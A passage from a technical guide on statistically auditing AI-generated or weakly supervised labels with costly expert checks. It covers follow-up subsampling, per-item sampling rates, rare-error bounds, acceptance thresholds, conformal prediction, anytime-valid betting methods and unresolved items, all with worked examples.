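In the earlier example, a panel of non-specialists settles 140 of the 200 hard items in the sample. Suppose the panel costs $60 an item, whether or not it reaches a verdict, and a specialist costs $400. Then C₀ = 60, C₁ = 0, C₂ = 400 and RR₁ = 0.7, so k is 2.16 and the user should follow up 46% of the 60 unsettled items, or about 28. With the 30 follow-ups used in that example, the hard sample would cost $24,000, compared with $80,000 if specialists checked all 200 items, and the standard error would rise only from 0.82 to 0.91 points. The saving depends on the non-specialists being right about the items they settle.

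The formula also treats the settled and unsettled items as equally variable. The panel found 21% of the settled labels wrong and the specialist found half of the unsettled labels wrong, so the unsettled items vary more. Accounting for this raises the best fraction from 46% to 53%, or about 32 items.

Carlson illustrates the savings with a survey of 2,000 people, of whom 500 answer by telephone at $100 each. Interviewers then visit some or all of the others, and half of those visited agree to answer, at $500 per completed interview. The survey costs $425,000 in total if they visit all 1,500 and $175,000 if they visit a random third. The weighted response rate is 62.5% either way. The smaller survey is less precise, equivalent to 568 equally weighted interviews instead of 1,250, but it costs $308 per equivalent interview instead of $340. Carlson also shows that the best k stays the same when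 some people in the follow-up do not answer, although the required size of the first phase changes.

The user needs an estimate of RR₁ before starting. According to *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs*, the best allocation depends heavily on whether the response rates are known or must be estimated. That study concerns a US business census with many target quantities, which makes it hard to define a single best fraction to follow up. It proposes following up a larger share of businesses in groups whose response rates are below target.

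### Setting a rate for each item

Stratified sampling gives every item in a group the same sampling rate. If a model estimates the uncertainty for each item, the user can set a separate rate for each one. Angelopoulos and colleagues derive the best rates for a setting in which new items keep arriving and even the cheap rating has a cost, so the user must decide how many items to rate cheaply as well as how many to send to an expert.

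Let H be the expensive rating, G the cheap one, c_h and c_g their costs, and MSE the average of (H − G)². The simpler of their two rules sends every item to the expert with the same probability:

π = √( (c_g / c_h) × MSE / (Var(H) − MSE) ).

π is 1 when the MSE is at or above the break-even point mentioned earlier, c_h/(c_h + c_g) times Var(H). Below that point, making the cheap rating more accurate or less expensive reduces the number of expert verdicts.

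Suppose hard items keep arriving, experts charge $400 a verdict, and the third model from the earlier example costs $1 an item to guess whether the overseer's label is wrong. The model guesses wrong on 8% of hard items, so MSE is 0.08, while Var(H) is 0.21. The rule gives a π of 3.9%. With $82,000, the user could run the model on about 4,900 items and get expert verdicts on 193 of them, for a standard error of 2.1 points. Spending the whole budget on experts would buy 205 verdicts, for a standard error of 3.2 points. But the running example has only 2,000 hard items, too few for this plan. Angelopoulos and colleagues leave the case of a limited list to future work.

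Their more flexible rule varies the rate with the expected squared error of the cheap rating, u(x), for an item with features x:

π(x) = min( γ√u(x), 1 ).

The square root of u(x) has the same role here as the standard deviation Sₕ in Neyman allocation. If the cheap rating is a well-calibrated probability p, then u(x) is p(1 − p). An item the model puts at 50% is therefore sent to the expert at about five times the rate of one it puts at 1%, although its expected squared error is 25 times as large. The constant γ depends on the costs and on a cut-off above which every item goes to the expert. The cut-off has no formula, but a computer can find it by trying a range of values.

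Angelopoulos and colleagues tested both rules on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models. They estimated how often GPT-4 would beat Claude 2.1. The expensive rating was a majority vote of ten evaluations by Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap one came from a much smaller model trained to predict those votes. They set the rates using comparisons between other models. To reach a typical error of 5 percentage points, the flexible rule needed about 40% of the budget that expensive ratings alone would have required. When they kept only the quarter of items with the lowest uncertainty and the quarter with the highest, it needed about 50%.

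These savings may not carry over to human experts, because an AI model can probably predict another model's verdicts more easily than a person's. In a separate test with human ratings of whether answers were correct and supported by a source, both rules improved on expensive ratings alone, but the flexible rule did little better than the fixed rate because the cheap model's uncertainty varied too little from item to item. Rates based on the model's actual errors, which nobody would know in practice, often did much better, so the main obstacle was poor uncertainty estimates.

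A new project also has no earlier data from which to estimate MSE or u(x). Angelopoulos and colleagues dealt with this by buying the expensive rating for each of the first 200 items. They included these ratings in the final estimate, but the advantage over using expensive ratings alone was smaller. At $400 a verdict, 200 hard items would cost $80,000, almost the whole budget in the running example. A new user should probably begin with two strata and a rough guess, then use the verdicts to set better rates for the next batch.

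### Protecting against a bad difficulty score

Item-by-item rates are also more vulnerable to a bad difficulty score, because they can give a wrong label a tiny chance of selection and therefore an extreme weight. Ten wrong labels with a one-in-a-thousand chance each would add almost 10,000 to the variance, compared with about 4,700 for everything else in the $82,000 plan. The standard error would rise from 0.69 to about 1.2 points.

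Low sampling rates do no harm where the score is accurate. For one question-answering system that Liu, Zou and colleagues studied, human judgments did not vary in the five strata with the lowest scores, so labeling fewer items there did not make the estimate less precise.

The remedy mentioned earlier is to mix in a uniform rate, and Li and colleagues work out how much to use. Let π be an item's score-based rate, π₀ the uniform rate and λ a number between 0 and 1. The two rates can be combined as a weighted average, (1 − λ)π + λπ₀, or as a geometric mixture proportional to π^(1−λ) × π₀^λ, rescaled to keep the expected number of verdicts the same. For an item with a score-based rate of 0.1% and a uniform rate of 4%, the weighted average with λ = 0.5 gives a rate of 2.05% and a weight of 49. The geometric mixture with the same λ gives a rate of about 0.6% and a weight of about 160 before rescaling.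 It therefore protects less against large weights, but it keeps more of the score's information and gave the most precise estimates in their test on an election survey.

The procedure for choosing λ collects some initial verdicts, fits a model of how large the predictions' errors tend to be, and calculates the variance each λ would produce. Because the fitted model may be wrong, the procedure allows its error estimates to be off by a certain amount and picks the λ with the lowest worst-case variance. With few initial verdicts, sampling stays close to uniform. As more verdicts arrive and the error model improves, sampling relies more on the score.

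In Li and colleagues' tests on survey and census data, the mixture was never less precise than either uniform or purely score-based sampling. They also tested it on three text-labelling tasks, using GPT-4o's stated confidence as the score. Sampling by confidence alone often gave wide intervals because the model was overconfident, and the mixture avoided this. Users must still decide how wrong the error model might be, and the researchers acknowledge that a poor choice can leave the sampling rates too close to uniform or too far from it.

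### Choosing the next item from the whole list

The sequential method that Zrnic and Candès proposed goes through the list in a fixed order and decides for each item whether to buy a verdict. It cannot return to a skipped item, even if the model later improves and the item begins to look doubtful. *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction. Before each purchase, its method gives every remaining item a probability of being next. It divides half of the total probability equally among these items and the other half in proportion to the model's uncertainty about each. The method then draws one item, buys its verdict and updates the model, repeating these steps until it has bought exactly the planned number of verdicts.

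The method also estimates the average at each step. It adds the verdicts from earlier steps to the model's predictions for all other items, then uses the new verdict to correct this total as in the difference estimator, replacing π with the probability of choosing that item next. The corrected total divided by the number of items is the estimate for that step. The final estimate is the average of these estimates over all steps, and it is unbiased for any number of verdicts.

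The method should improve most on the older one when the model's errors mostly go in one direction. In an idealized case where the sampling follows the true errors, the older method's variance is up to 1/(1 − b²) times as large, where b is the sum of the signed errors divided by the sum of their absolute values. The third model in the running example misses 120 wrong labels and falsely flags 40 correct ones, so b is (120 − 40)/160 = 0.5 and the older method's variance would be up to a third larger.

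Wu and colleagues compared the methods on seven datasets, using ten budgets from 2.5% to 25% of the items. Their method was more precise than the fixed-order method at all ten budgets on five datasets and at nine on a sixth. On the seventh, a dataset of chemical compounds tested against HIV, it was more precise at only three.

Pro-active sampling did worse than uniform sampling without predictions at every budget on the HIV data and on a Pew survey about online scams. On those two datasets and a third about malware, it also did worse than uniform sampling combined with the model's predictions. Updating the model after each new verdict tended to make its predictions worse on all three. When Wu and colleagues kept the original model throughout, pro-active sampling beat uniform sampling with predictions on all three. But on the three datasets where updates had improved the predictions, keeping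 the original model removed pro-active sampling's advantage. A user should therefore check on held-out verdicts that updates help before updating the model during the draw.

There was a more serious problem with an eighth dataset of 142,404 card transactions, of which only 223 were fraudulent. With verdicts on 2.5% of the transactions, the 95% intervals from pro-active sampling contained the true fraud rate only 64.6% of the time, compared with 92.1% for uniform sampling. Uniform sampling would find between five and six frauds on average at that budget, which is already too few for the usual interval. Wu and colleagues suspect that the model worsened the problem. It gave 39 of the frauds a probability below 1%, so they were less likely to be drawn, and a sample that missed them would make the estimates of both the fraud rate and its uncertainty too small.

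### When errors are rare

Medical researchers know this problem from studies of screening tests, in which few people with a negative result have a definitive examination. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy. If two of those 40 have cancer, the corrected estimate is that the scan detects 77% of cancers. The estimate rises to 87% if only one does and to 100% if none does, so one patient's biopsy result can change it by ten points or more.

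Cronin and Vickers then simulated a study of 5,000 people, of whom 10% had the disease. The chance of a definitive examination rose with the test score, from 0.6% in the lowest tenth to 34% in the highest, and averaged 10%. In 83% of 2,000 runs, nobody examined in the lowest fifth of scores had the disease. They used the results to estimate how well the test separated sick people from healthy ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The true value was 0.75, but the middle 95% of the estimates ran from 0.58 to 0.86, and only 77% of the 95% confidence intervals contained it.

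The correction was valid, since the chance of an examination depended only on the test score and the estimates averaged 0.758. It failed because a small number of low-scoring cases carried so much weight. A further simulation confirms this. Coverage fell to 67% when 60% of people had an examination but almost nobody with a low score did, and it was 93% when only 10% had one but the chances were more even. The number of errors found among the apparently safe items matters more than the total number of verdicts.

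The same thing can happen in the running example if the easy labels are more accurate than assumed. With an error rate of 0.2%, the 8,000 easy items would contain 16 wrong labels, and a sample of 400 would miss all of them about 44% of the time. The usual formulas would then give an estimate of zero errors with a standard error of zero.

If a share p of the labels is wrong, the chance that n random checks find no errors is about (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 400 checks without an error, the user can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.75%, or fewer than 60 wrong labels among the 8,000. After 1,970 checks without an error, the limit is 0.15%, or 12 labels.

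If a sample contains no errors, the upper limit on the number of wrong labels in the stratum is about 3/π, where π is the inclusion probability. That is 60 labels when π is 5% and 3,000 when π is 0.1%, whatever the size of the stratum. A user who wants to certify that errors are rare therefore needs to sample the items that look safest at a substantial rate, even though a rule that minimizes variance would sample them at a low one.

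A strict limit can also be expensive. Showing that fewer than one label in 1,000 is wrong takes about 3,000 checks with no errors, which would cost $15,000 for easy items and $1.2 million for hard ones. The labels are also likely to pass only if they are considerably better than the limit. If one label in 2,000 is wrong, 3,000 checks will find at least one error 78% of the time, so the user should either plan a larger sample or decide before the draw how many errors to allow.

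## Setting an acceptance threshold from the weighted sample

In the running example, the weighted estimate of 7.6% is above the 5% that the user can tolerate, so they can't accept all 10,000 labels, though they may be able to accept most. To find out how many, the user calculates an upper confidence limit on the error rate for a strict gate, then repeats this for looser gates until the limit exceeds 5%.

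### Loosening the gate in steps

Suppose the user split the 2,000 hard items by trust score before the draw, into 1,000 moderately hard and 1,000 very hard ones, and drew 100 from each. The overseer mislabels 10% of the moderately hard items and 50% of the very hard ones, which makes 600 errors, as before. The 400 easy verdicts stay the same.

For each gate, the user applies the Horvitz-Thompson estimator to the accepted labels only and divides the result by their number. The one-sided 95% upper limit is this estimated error rate plus 1.645 standard errors. The multiplier is lower than the usual 1.96 because the user cares only about the error rate being higher than it looks. If the experts again find the average number of errors in each stratum, the limits are as follows:

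| Labels the gate accepts | Number | Estimated wrong | Error rate | Standard error | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8,000 | 160 | 2.0% | 0.68 points | 3.1% |
| Easy and moderately hard | 9,000 | 260 | 2.9% | 0.69 points | 4.0% |
| All | 10,000 | 760 | 7.6% | 0.78 points | 8.9% |

The loosest threshold that meets the tolerance accepts the easy and moderately hard labels. The user can also correct the 18 of these labels that the experts found to be wrong, and add the 100 very hard items the experts checked, using their verdicts as labels.

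The same verdicts can be used to test all three gates while keeping the overall risk at 5%, if the user tests from the strictest gate outward. The user can end up with a gate that is too loose only by passing the first gate in the sequence whose true error rate exceeds the tolerance. That happens only if its limit comes out too low, which has a probability of 5%. Computing limits for 20 gates and picking the loosest one that passes is riskier, because every bad gate is another chance for a limit to be too low.

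These limits use a normal approximation, which is somewhat optimistic when the easy sample contains only eight errors. An exact binomial calculation for the easy labels gives about 3.6% instead of 3.1%. For the gate that also accepts moderately hard labels, a cautious user could take an exact 97.5% limit in each stratum, 3.9% and 17.6%, and add up the errors they imply. This gives 5.4%, which would rule the gate out. The method is stricter than necessary, since both strata are unlikely to be at their limits at once, but it shows that the decision is close. Planning for 1,000 easy verdicts instead of 400 would lower the cautious limit to about 4.7%, for another $3,000 at $5 a verdict.

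A limit on the average can also hide a group with many wrong labels. Among the 9,000 accepted labels, the upper limit for the moderately hard ones alone is 14.7%. If those labels matter more for training than the easy ones, the user should set a separate tolerance for them.

### Sending the rest to experts

Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, use a weighted limit in a similar way, but experts label the items that the gate rejects. Their method starts with an AI label and an uncertainty score for every item. It then works as follows:

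1. Draw items at random, toss a biased coin for each one with a known probability π of heads, and buy an expert label if it comes up heads.
2. For each possible threshold u, use the weighted results to compute an upper confidence limit on the share of the dataset that has a wrong AI label and an uncertainty of u or less.
3. Set the threshold at the lowest uncertainty for which this limit exceeds the tolerance.
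4. Have experts label every item at or above the threshold, and keep the AI labels below it.

With a 95% limit, the finished dataset meets the tolerance with probability at least 95%. The proof uses the argument about testing gates in order. The share of wrong labels can only rise as the threshold rises, so there is a lowest uncertainty u* at which that share becomes too high. The method fails only if it sets its threshold above u*, which can happen only if the limit at u* is too low. So only that one limit has to hold, even though the method computes one for every item. The proof treats the dataset as fixed and relies only on the random draw. The guarantee therefore holds even if the uncertainty scores are bad, but experts then have to label more items.

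Candès and colleagues ran the method 1,000 times on each of several datasets, with a tolerance of 5%. GPT-4o produced the AI labels and uncertainty scores for the text tasks, and an image classifier produced them for ImageNet, a collection of photographs. The table compares the method with accepting every AI label and with a fixed rule that accepts labels with an uncertainty below 10%.

| Task | Error, AI labels only | Error, fixed rule | Share of items left to the AI | Error in 95% of runs at most |
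|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias of articles | 37.7% | 3.0% | 13.8% | 4.1% |
| Stance on global warming | 24.8% | 10.1% | 28.1% | 4.6% |
| Misinformation | 18.6% | 7.1% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| ImageNet | 21.7% | 3.2% | 59.6% | 4.7% |

The new method, shown in the last two columns, met the tolerance on all four tasks, while the fixed rule failed to meet it on two. A second model can increase the savings. On the political bias task, experts could skip about 14% of the items with GPT-4o alone and about 8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone. When Candès and colleagues trained a router to choose between the two models for each article and to estimate its uncertainty, the figure rose to 42%.

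The tolerance applies to the whole dataset, including the expert labels. On the political bias task, the AI supplied only about 14% of the labels, so an overall error of 4% means that between a fifth and a third of the AI's labels were wrong. That may be acceptable to someone who wants a finished dataset, but it would be a poor result for a gate that discards the rejected items, because only the AI's labels would be left.

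The method also assumes that experts can label everything above the threshold. In the running example, the limit as a share of all 10,000 items is 3.6% if the user accepts the easy and moderately hard labels and 8.9% if the user accepts all of them, so the 1,000 very hard items go to experts. The user already has verdicts on 100 of these, and the other 900 would cost $360,000 at $400 each. Experts may be unable to answer some items, and most of those are probably in the very hard stratum.

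### Guarantees for accepted labels

Other methods apply the tolerance to the *accepted labels*. The method in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* estimates how many wrong labels a threshold would accept. Suppose it estimates from the calibration sample that 760 labels on the list are wrong, and a fifth of the known wrong labels score above some threshold. Accepting every label above that threshold would then include about 152 wrong ones. The threshold passes if 152 is no more than 5% of all the labels accepted, and the method chooses the loosest threshold that passes. On difficult maths problems, with a target of 5%, about 4.7% of the accepted labels were wrong, compared with 11.3% for a competing method.

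This guarantee is an average over repeated runs, so the error rate in any one run can exceed 5%. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) offers a stronger guarantee for AI judges. At a chosen confidence level, the error rate among the verdicts the judge gives stays below the tolerance. Both methods need calibration items from the same distribution as the remaining items. A simple random sample from the list meets this requirement, but a sample that draws hard items at twice the rate of other items needs weights.

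### Conformal prediction with sampling weights

*Design-based conformal prediction* (Wieczorek, 2023) shows how to add sampling weights to conformal prediction, the ranking method behind many gates. The user ranks the calibration scores as usual but counts each one by its weight. The user also adds the new item to the ranking, giving it an infinitely high score and the weight it would have had in the sample.

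Suppose the user wants a gate that catches 90% of wrong labels. The sample contains 68 wrong labels, and in this example the 50 very hard ones have the lowest trust scores, followed by the 10 moderately hard ones and then the eight easy ones. The unweighted rule sets the threshold at the 63rd-lowest score, which belongs to the third easy error. But each easy error represents 20 wrong labels and each very hard or moderately hard error represents 10, so the 68 errors represent 760. A gate with that threshold would catch 50 × 10 + 10 × 10 + 3 × 20 = 660 of the 760, or 87%.

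The weighted rule adds 20 to the 760 for a new easy item and sets the threshold at the score where the running total reaches 90% of 780, or 702. That happens at the sixth easy error, so the gate catches 720 of the 760. The unweighted gate was too loose because the sample contained too few of the confident mistakes that are hardest to catch.

Ignoring the weights can also make a method too cautious. In one of Wieczorek's simulations, each calibration sample of 200 California schools deliberately included more of the schools whose test results were hard to predict. Without weights, intervals meant to contain the true result 80% of the time did so about 87.5% of the time. Weighting brought this down to 80% and made the intervals about 16% shorter.

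The proof covers independent draws with replacement. In Wieczorek's simulations, which used sampling without replacement like the user's in the running example, coverage stayed close to the target. The proof does not extend to a stratified sample taken as a whole, but the user can apply the method to each stratum separately. This gives a guarantee for hard items alone. An overall guarantee can't do this, because good coverage of easy items can make up for poor coverage of hard ones.

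Each stratum then needs enough known errors of its own. With 60 wrong labels from the hard stratum, the 90% threshold is the 55th score. With only eight from the easy stratum, the threshold would be the ninth score, which doesn't exist, so the gate would have to reject every easy label. The easy stratum needs at least nine known errors to have a threshold.

The choice of method therefore depends on which error rate the user needs to limit:

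| Method | What the guarantee covers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Candès and colleagues | The whole dataset, after experts label the rejected items | A high error rate among the AI's labels |
| *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* | The accepted verdicts | A high error rate among the harder accepted items |
| *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* | The accepted labels, on average over repeated runs | A bad result in one particular run |
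| Wieczorek, all items together | One new item drawn from the list | Lower coverage for hard items |
| Wieczorek, each stratum separately | One new item from that stratum | A bad result from one particular calibration sample |

The weighted limits at the start of this section cover the accepted labels on one particular list. These are usually what matter to a user who discards rejected items and trains on the rest.

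### Stopping as soon as the evidence is clear

An ordinary confidence limit is valid only if the user fixed the sample size in advance. A user who recalculates it after every verdict and stops when it first drops below 5% has many chances to stop on a lucky run. *Anytime-valid* methods give limits that hold at every sample size at once with probability 95%, so the user can check the results as often as they like and stop at any time.

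Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2024), in *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets*, build such a method on an imaginary bet, for items that arrive one at a time. For each possible gate, a gambler starts with $1 and bets that the gate's error rate is below the tolerance τ. Let yᵢ be 1 if the gate accepts item i and its label is wrong, and let ξᵢ be 1 if the user buys a verdict on it, which happens with probability πᵢ. After t items, the gambler has

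Wₜ = Πᵢ (1 + λᵢ (τ − ξᵢyᵢ/πᵢ)) dollars,

where the product (Π) runs over those items and λᵢ is the size of the bet, which the gambler must choose before seeing item i. The gambler gains a little from each item unless a verdict shows that the gate accepted a wrong label, and then loses a lot. The weighted loss ξᵢyᵢ/πᵢ averages to the gate's true error rate, so if that rate is τ or higher, the gambler can't expect to make money. A mathematical result called Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever reaching $20 to 1 in 20. If the gambler does reach $20, the user can reject the idea that the gate is too loose, with 95% confidence.

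Xu and colleagues begin with the strictest gate and move past a gate only after the gambler has reached $20 for that gate. Like Candès and colleagues, they need an error measure that never falls as the gate loosens, such as wrong accepted labels as a share of all items.

The lowest sampling probability limits how much the gambler can bet. The gambler's money must never fall below zero, even if the next item is a wrong label with the largest possible weight, so λ can't exceed 1/(1/π_min − τ). With τ and π_min both at 5%, the maximum λ is about 0.05. If the gambler bets half of that, each wrong label that a verdict reveals halves the money, and every other item adds 0.125%. If 2% of the labels are wrong, reaching $20 would typically take about 5,400 items and 270 verdicts.

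Very low sampling probabilities make this much slower. Even if no label is wrong and the gambler always bets the maximum, reaching $20 takes about 1,200 items when π_min is 5% and about 60,000 when it is 0.1%. If the user buys verdicts on 5% of items overall in both cases, the first takes about 60 verdicts and the second about 3,000. A tiny π_min slows the gambler on every item because each bet has to allow for the worst case.

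A model's predictions of the errors can speed up the process, as in the difference estimator. Bad predictions slow it down but don't affect the guarantee. In tests on simulated data and ImageNet, Xu and colleagues found that, for the same number of labels, choosing items by predicted uncertainty led to looser safe thresholds than labelling everything or sampling at a uniform rate.

### Auditing 33,403 wildlife labels

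*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) applies the betting approach to a fixed list of species labels on 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya. Landowners there can earn money for improving biodiversity, and wrong labels could change how much they receive. The paper's method, ATLAS, groups records by submitted species and camera station, and a statistical model learns from past audits which corrections are likely in each group. For each audit, ATLAS gives more weight to large, uncertain groups, but every unaudited record has some chance of selection. It then uses the new verdict to correct the model's predictions, as in the difference estimator. For each possible value of the true rate, one gambler bets that the rate is higher and another that it is lower. The confidence interval consists of the values at which neither has won enough to rule the value out.

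Lin and colleagues repeated the audit 100 times with each anytime-valid method and counted the verdicts it took to estimate the error rate to within 2 percentage points, at 95.5% confidence:

| Method | Can the user stop early? | Median verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | Yes | 603 |
| ATLAS with simple random sampling | Yes | 814 |
| Method designed for financial audits, using predictions | Yes | 2,016 |
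| Confidence sequence from 2020 | Yes | 4,021 |
| Normal approximation | No | 1,481 |
| Serfling's inequality | No | 4,154 |

Most of the improvement on the 2020 method came from the model's predictions and the way ATLAS uses them, since ATLAS needed only 814 verdicts even with simple random sampling. Choosing the records carefully reduced that number by another 211. Serfling's inequality, an exact bound for samples of fixed size, required almost three times as many verdicts as the normal approximation.

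ATLAS sometimes needs more verdicts than the normal approximation. It needed 1,394 compared with 748 on a set of corrected ImageNet labels, and 281 compared with 119 on a set of labelled names in news text. These comparisons unfairly favoured the normal approximation, because Lin and colleagues gave it the true variance, which a real user wouldn't know. They also note that careful selection helps little when all groups are about equally uncertain.

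They also tested a method that needs fewer verdicts and relies on the statistical model instead of the bets. They used it to estimate a measure of species diversity, which was 8.16 according to the submitted labels and 4.94 after the experts' corrections. The method needed a median of 250 verdicts to estimate this to within 5%. The interval at the stopping point contained the true value in 96 of 100 audits, but every interval up to that point contained it in only 71. A user who chose when to stop would therefore have had less protection than the stated 95.5%.

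Anytime-valid methods also exist for continuing streams of AI labels. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines the outputs of several AI judges with human labels and keeps a minimum audit probability for every item. On comparisons from Chatbot Arena, the method took about 870 human labels to produce an interval 10 percentage points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method.

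For a gate, the user may be able to stop sooner than these figures suggest, because they only need to know whether the error rate is below the 5% tolerance, not what it is to within 2 points. That takes few verdicts if the true rate is far from 5% and many if it is close.

### When the labels change after calibration

If next month's items differ from this month's only in their mix of difficulty, so that the error rate within each stratum stays the same, the user can reweight the old verdicts. Suppose 60% of the new items are easy, 20% are moderately hard and 20% are very hard. The gate that accepts easy and moderately hard labels would then have an error rate of 4.0% instead of 2.9%. The upper limit on that rate would rise from 4.0% to about 5.5%, so the user would have to tighten the gate or collect more verdicts.

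In *Predicting Current Outcomes From Historical Survey Data With Weighted Conformal Prediction*, Lee, Jung and Hong (2026) develop this idea for national health surveys. They predict the cholesterol levels of today's US population from earlier surveys that measured cholesterol, using weights that correct for the original sampling design and later changes in the population. They have to estimate those changes, and errors in the estimates weaken the guarantee. The method also assumes that people with the same characteristics have the same distribution of outcomes as before. For labels, this means that the overseer must be as accurate on each kind of item as it was last month. A new version of the overseer could easily break that assumption, and reweighting old verdicts would not reveal it.

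Detecting such a change requires new verdicts, including some on labels that the gate accepts. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, adjust the gate as these verdicts arrive. An expert reviews every label with confidence below the threshold and a random share γ of those above it. When a spot check finds a wrong label above the threshold, the threshold rises sharply, because that label represents 1/γ wrong labels. When the expert finds a wrong label below the threshold, the threshold falls slightly. If the user wants at most 10% of wrong labels to escape review and spot-checks 5% of the accepted labels, each error found by a spot check moves the threshold 170 times as far as one found below it.

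The guarantee makes no assumption about the data, so it holds even if the overseer suddenly gets worse, but it applies to the long run. With γ at 5% and a step size of 0.01, the expected share of errors that escape review is within 120/n of the target, where n is the expected number of errors so far. That margin is 16 percentage points after 760 errors and one point after 12,000. A larger step size tightens the bound but makes the threshold swing more widely.

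Gibbs and colleagues also give a version that limits unreviewed wrong labels as a share of *all* decisions, which is closer to what a user training on the labels needs. With the same settings, this share can exceed its target by at most 120/T after T decisions, or 1.2 percentage points after 10,000.

In their tests on unsafe AI responses, text annotation and image labels, error rates were mostly close to the target, though two of their three algorithms slightly exceeded it on one safety benchmark. They assume the expert is always right. If an expert shared the overseer's mistakes, spot checks would miss those errors and the threshold would settle too low. The update rule doesn't cover items on which the expert can't reach a verdict, and counting them as correct would also make the threshold settle too low.

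## Sampled items that do not get a verdict

The weighted estimate needs a verdict on every item drawn, but some hard items will not get one. An expert may answer "can't tell", a panel may fail to agree, or the records needed to decide may no longer exist. Suppose this happens to 50 of the 200 hard items in the running example, and the experts find 45 wrong labels among the other 150.

The easiest course is to drop the 50 unresolved items and use the rest. Since 45 is 30% of 150, this gives 600 wrong labels in the hard stratum and an error rate of 7.6% for the whole list. But the experts probably settled those 150 because they were easier to settle, so easy-case selection bias is back, this time inside the sample. In Carlson's formula, its size is

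bias = (error rate of resolved items − error rate of unresolved items) × unresolved share.

If the unresolved labels are wrong as often as the others, the 7.6% estimate has no bias. If 30 of the 50 are wrong, the bias is (30% − 60%) × 25%, which makes the estimate 7.5 points too low for the hard stratum and 1.5 points too low for the list. *Model Evaluation in the Dark* (2025) likewise warns that ignoring unlabeled items in a classifier's test set generally biases the accuracy figure, unless the labels are missing completely at random.

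Drawing replacements doesn't help. To get 50 more verdicts, the user would have to try about 67 more hard items, and the experts would again settle the easier ones. The standard error would fall from 0.91 to 0.82 points, so the user would be more confident in an estimate that is still 1.5 points too low.

Under FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), the British regulator's standard on audit sampling, auditors replace a sampled item only when the planned check doesn't apply to it, for instance because a cheque was properly voided. If the paperwork is missing and no other check is suitable, the auditor must count the item as an error. By the same reasoning, a user may replace a blank test entry that should never have been in the sampling frame, but not an item that nobody could settle.

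Unresolved items should therefore stay in the data. *AcuityBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models judge the urgency of medical cases, scores standard accuracy only on cases with enough agreement among doctors. It puts the disputed cases in a separate set, along with the spread of the doctors' judgments. Readers can then see how many cases the accuracy score excludes, which for one source was 61 of the 369 kept.

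### Trying again with a random part

The user should try harder to settle the items before making any statistical adjustment. The Hansen-Hurwitz design requires this for only a random subset of the items. Suppose the user sends 25 of the 50 to a specialist, so that each has a weight of 10 × 2 = 20. The specialist settles 20, finds 10 wrong labels among them, and cannot settle the other five.

The resolved share also needs weights. Smith calculates it for the General Social Survey as

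r = (c₁ + k × c₂) / e,

where c₁ is the number of interviews completed in the first phase, c₂ the number completed in the follow-up, 1/k the fraction followed up and e the number of eligible households in the full sample. For the hard items this is (150 + 2 × 20)/200 = 95%, up from 75%.

The 2004 survey had a response rate of 70.4%. Smith's weights imply that about 410 of the 1,086 people in the follow-up gave an interview. In two other surveys that Smith describes, about 40% of the people in the follow-up sample responded. A second attempt can therefore leave many cases unresolved, even with experienced interviewers.

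One of those two, the National Survey of Family Growth, changed its methods for the second attempt. It used its most productive interviewers, adjusted the payments and relied more on other people's answers to its screening questions. The second attempt brought in older people, whereas the first had attracted more teenagers. For labels, a second attempt might involve a different kind of expert, more time or access to the original records, since asking a similar expert the same question may only produce another "can't tell".

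Carlson revised the cost formula for follow-ups that don't always succeed. If the first phase covers M items and settles a share RR₁ of them, and the follow-up settles a share RR₂ of those it attempts, the total cost is

M × (C₀ + C₁RR₁ + C₂(1 − RR₁)RR₂ / k).

As before, C₀ is the cost of a first attempt, and C₁ and C₂ are the costs per item settled in each phase. The number of equally weighted verdicts that would be as precise is now

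M × (RR₁ + P₂)² / (RR₁ + P₂k), where P₂ = (1 − RR₁)RR₂.

The best k stays the same because P₂ multiplies both terms in the cost per verdict that depend on k, so it cancels out. In Carlson's telephone survey, the best plan is to start with 3,483 people and visit 45% of those who don't answer. This gives the same precision as starting with 2,000 people and visiting everyone who doesn't answer, and it costs $379,000 instead of $425,000.

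The formula includes the cost of only the follow-ups that succeed, but specialists usually charge for every attempt. If a specialist charges $400 an attempt and settles half the items, each verdict costs $800 on average. In the earlier example of a $60 panel that settles 70% of the items, using $800 instead of $400 lowers the best fraction to follow up from 46% to 33%.

### Reweighting the resolved items

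If items remain unresolved, the user can give the resolved ones more weight. The 150 resolved hard items would each represent 2,000/150 = 13.3 items instead of 10, which again gives 7.6%. This is the same calculation as dropping the 50 unresolved items, so it has the same potential bias. But reweighting makes explicit the assumption that resolved and unresolved labels in the stratum are wrong equally often, so others can question it.

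Statisticians call a less demanding version of this assumption "missing at random". It requires settled and unresolved items to have the same error rate only among items with the same recorded features. Suppose 40 of the 50 unresolved items came from the very hard half of the stratum. The experts found 36 wrong labels among the 60 very hard items they settled, and 9 among the 90 moderately hard ones. Reweighting each half separately gives an estimate of 600 + 100 = 700 wrong labels in the stratum, which raises the estimated error rate for the whole list from 7.6% to 8.6%.

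Finer groups can't correct for anything the log doesn't record. In work on selectively observed outcomes, Liu and colleagues point out that the assumption may fail when people act on "soft information", such as interviews, free text or documents that were never included in the data. An expert who declines an item because it seems odd is using such information, and the same oddity may have misled the weak overseer.

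### Reporting bounds

The user can avoid the assumption by working out what would follow if every unresolved label were right, and then if every one were wrong. In the running example the easy stratum contributes 160 wrong labels as before, and each unresolved item represents 10:

| Treatment of the 50 unresolved items | Wrong labels, hard stratum | Error rate, whole list |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 450 | 6.1% |
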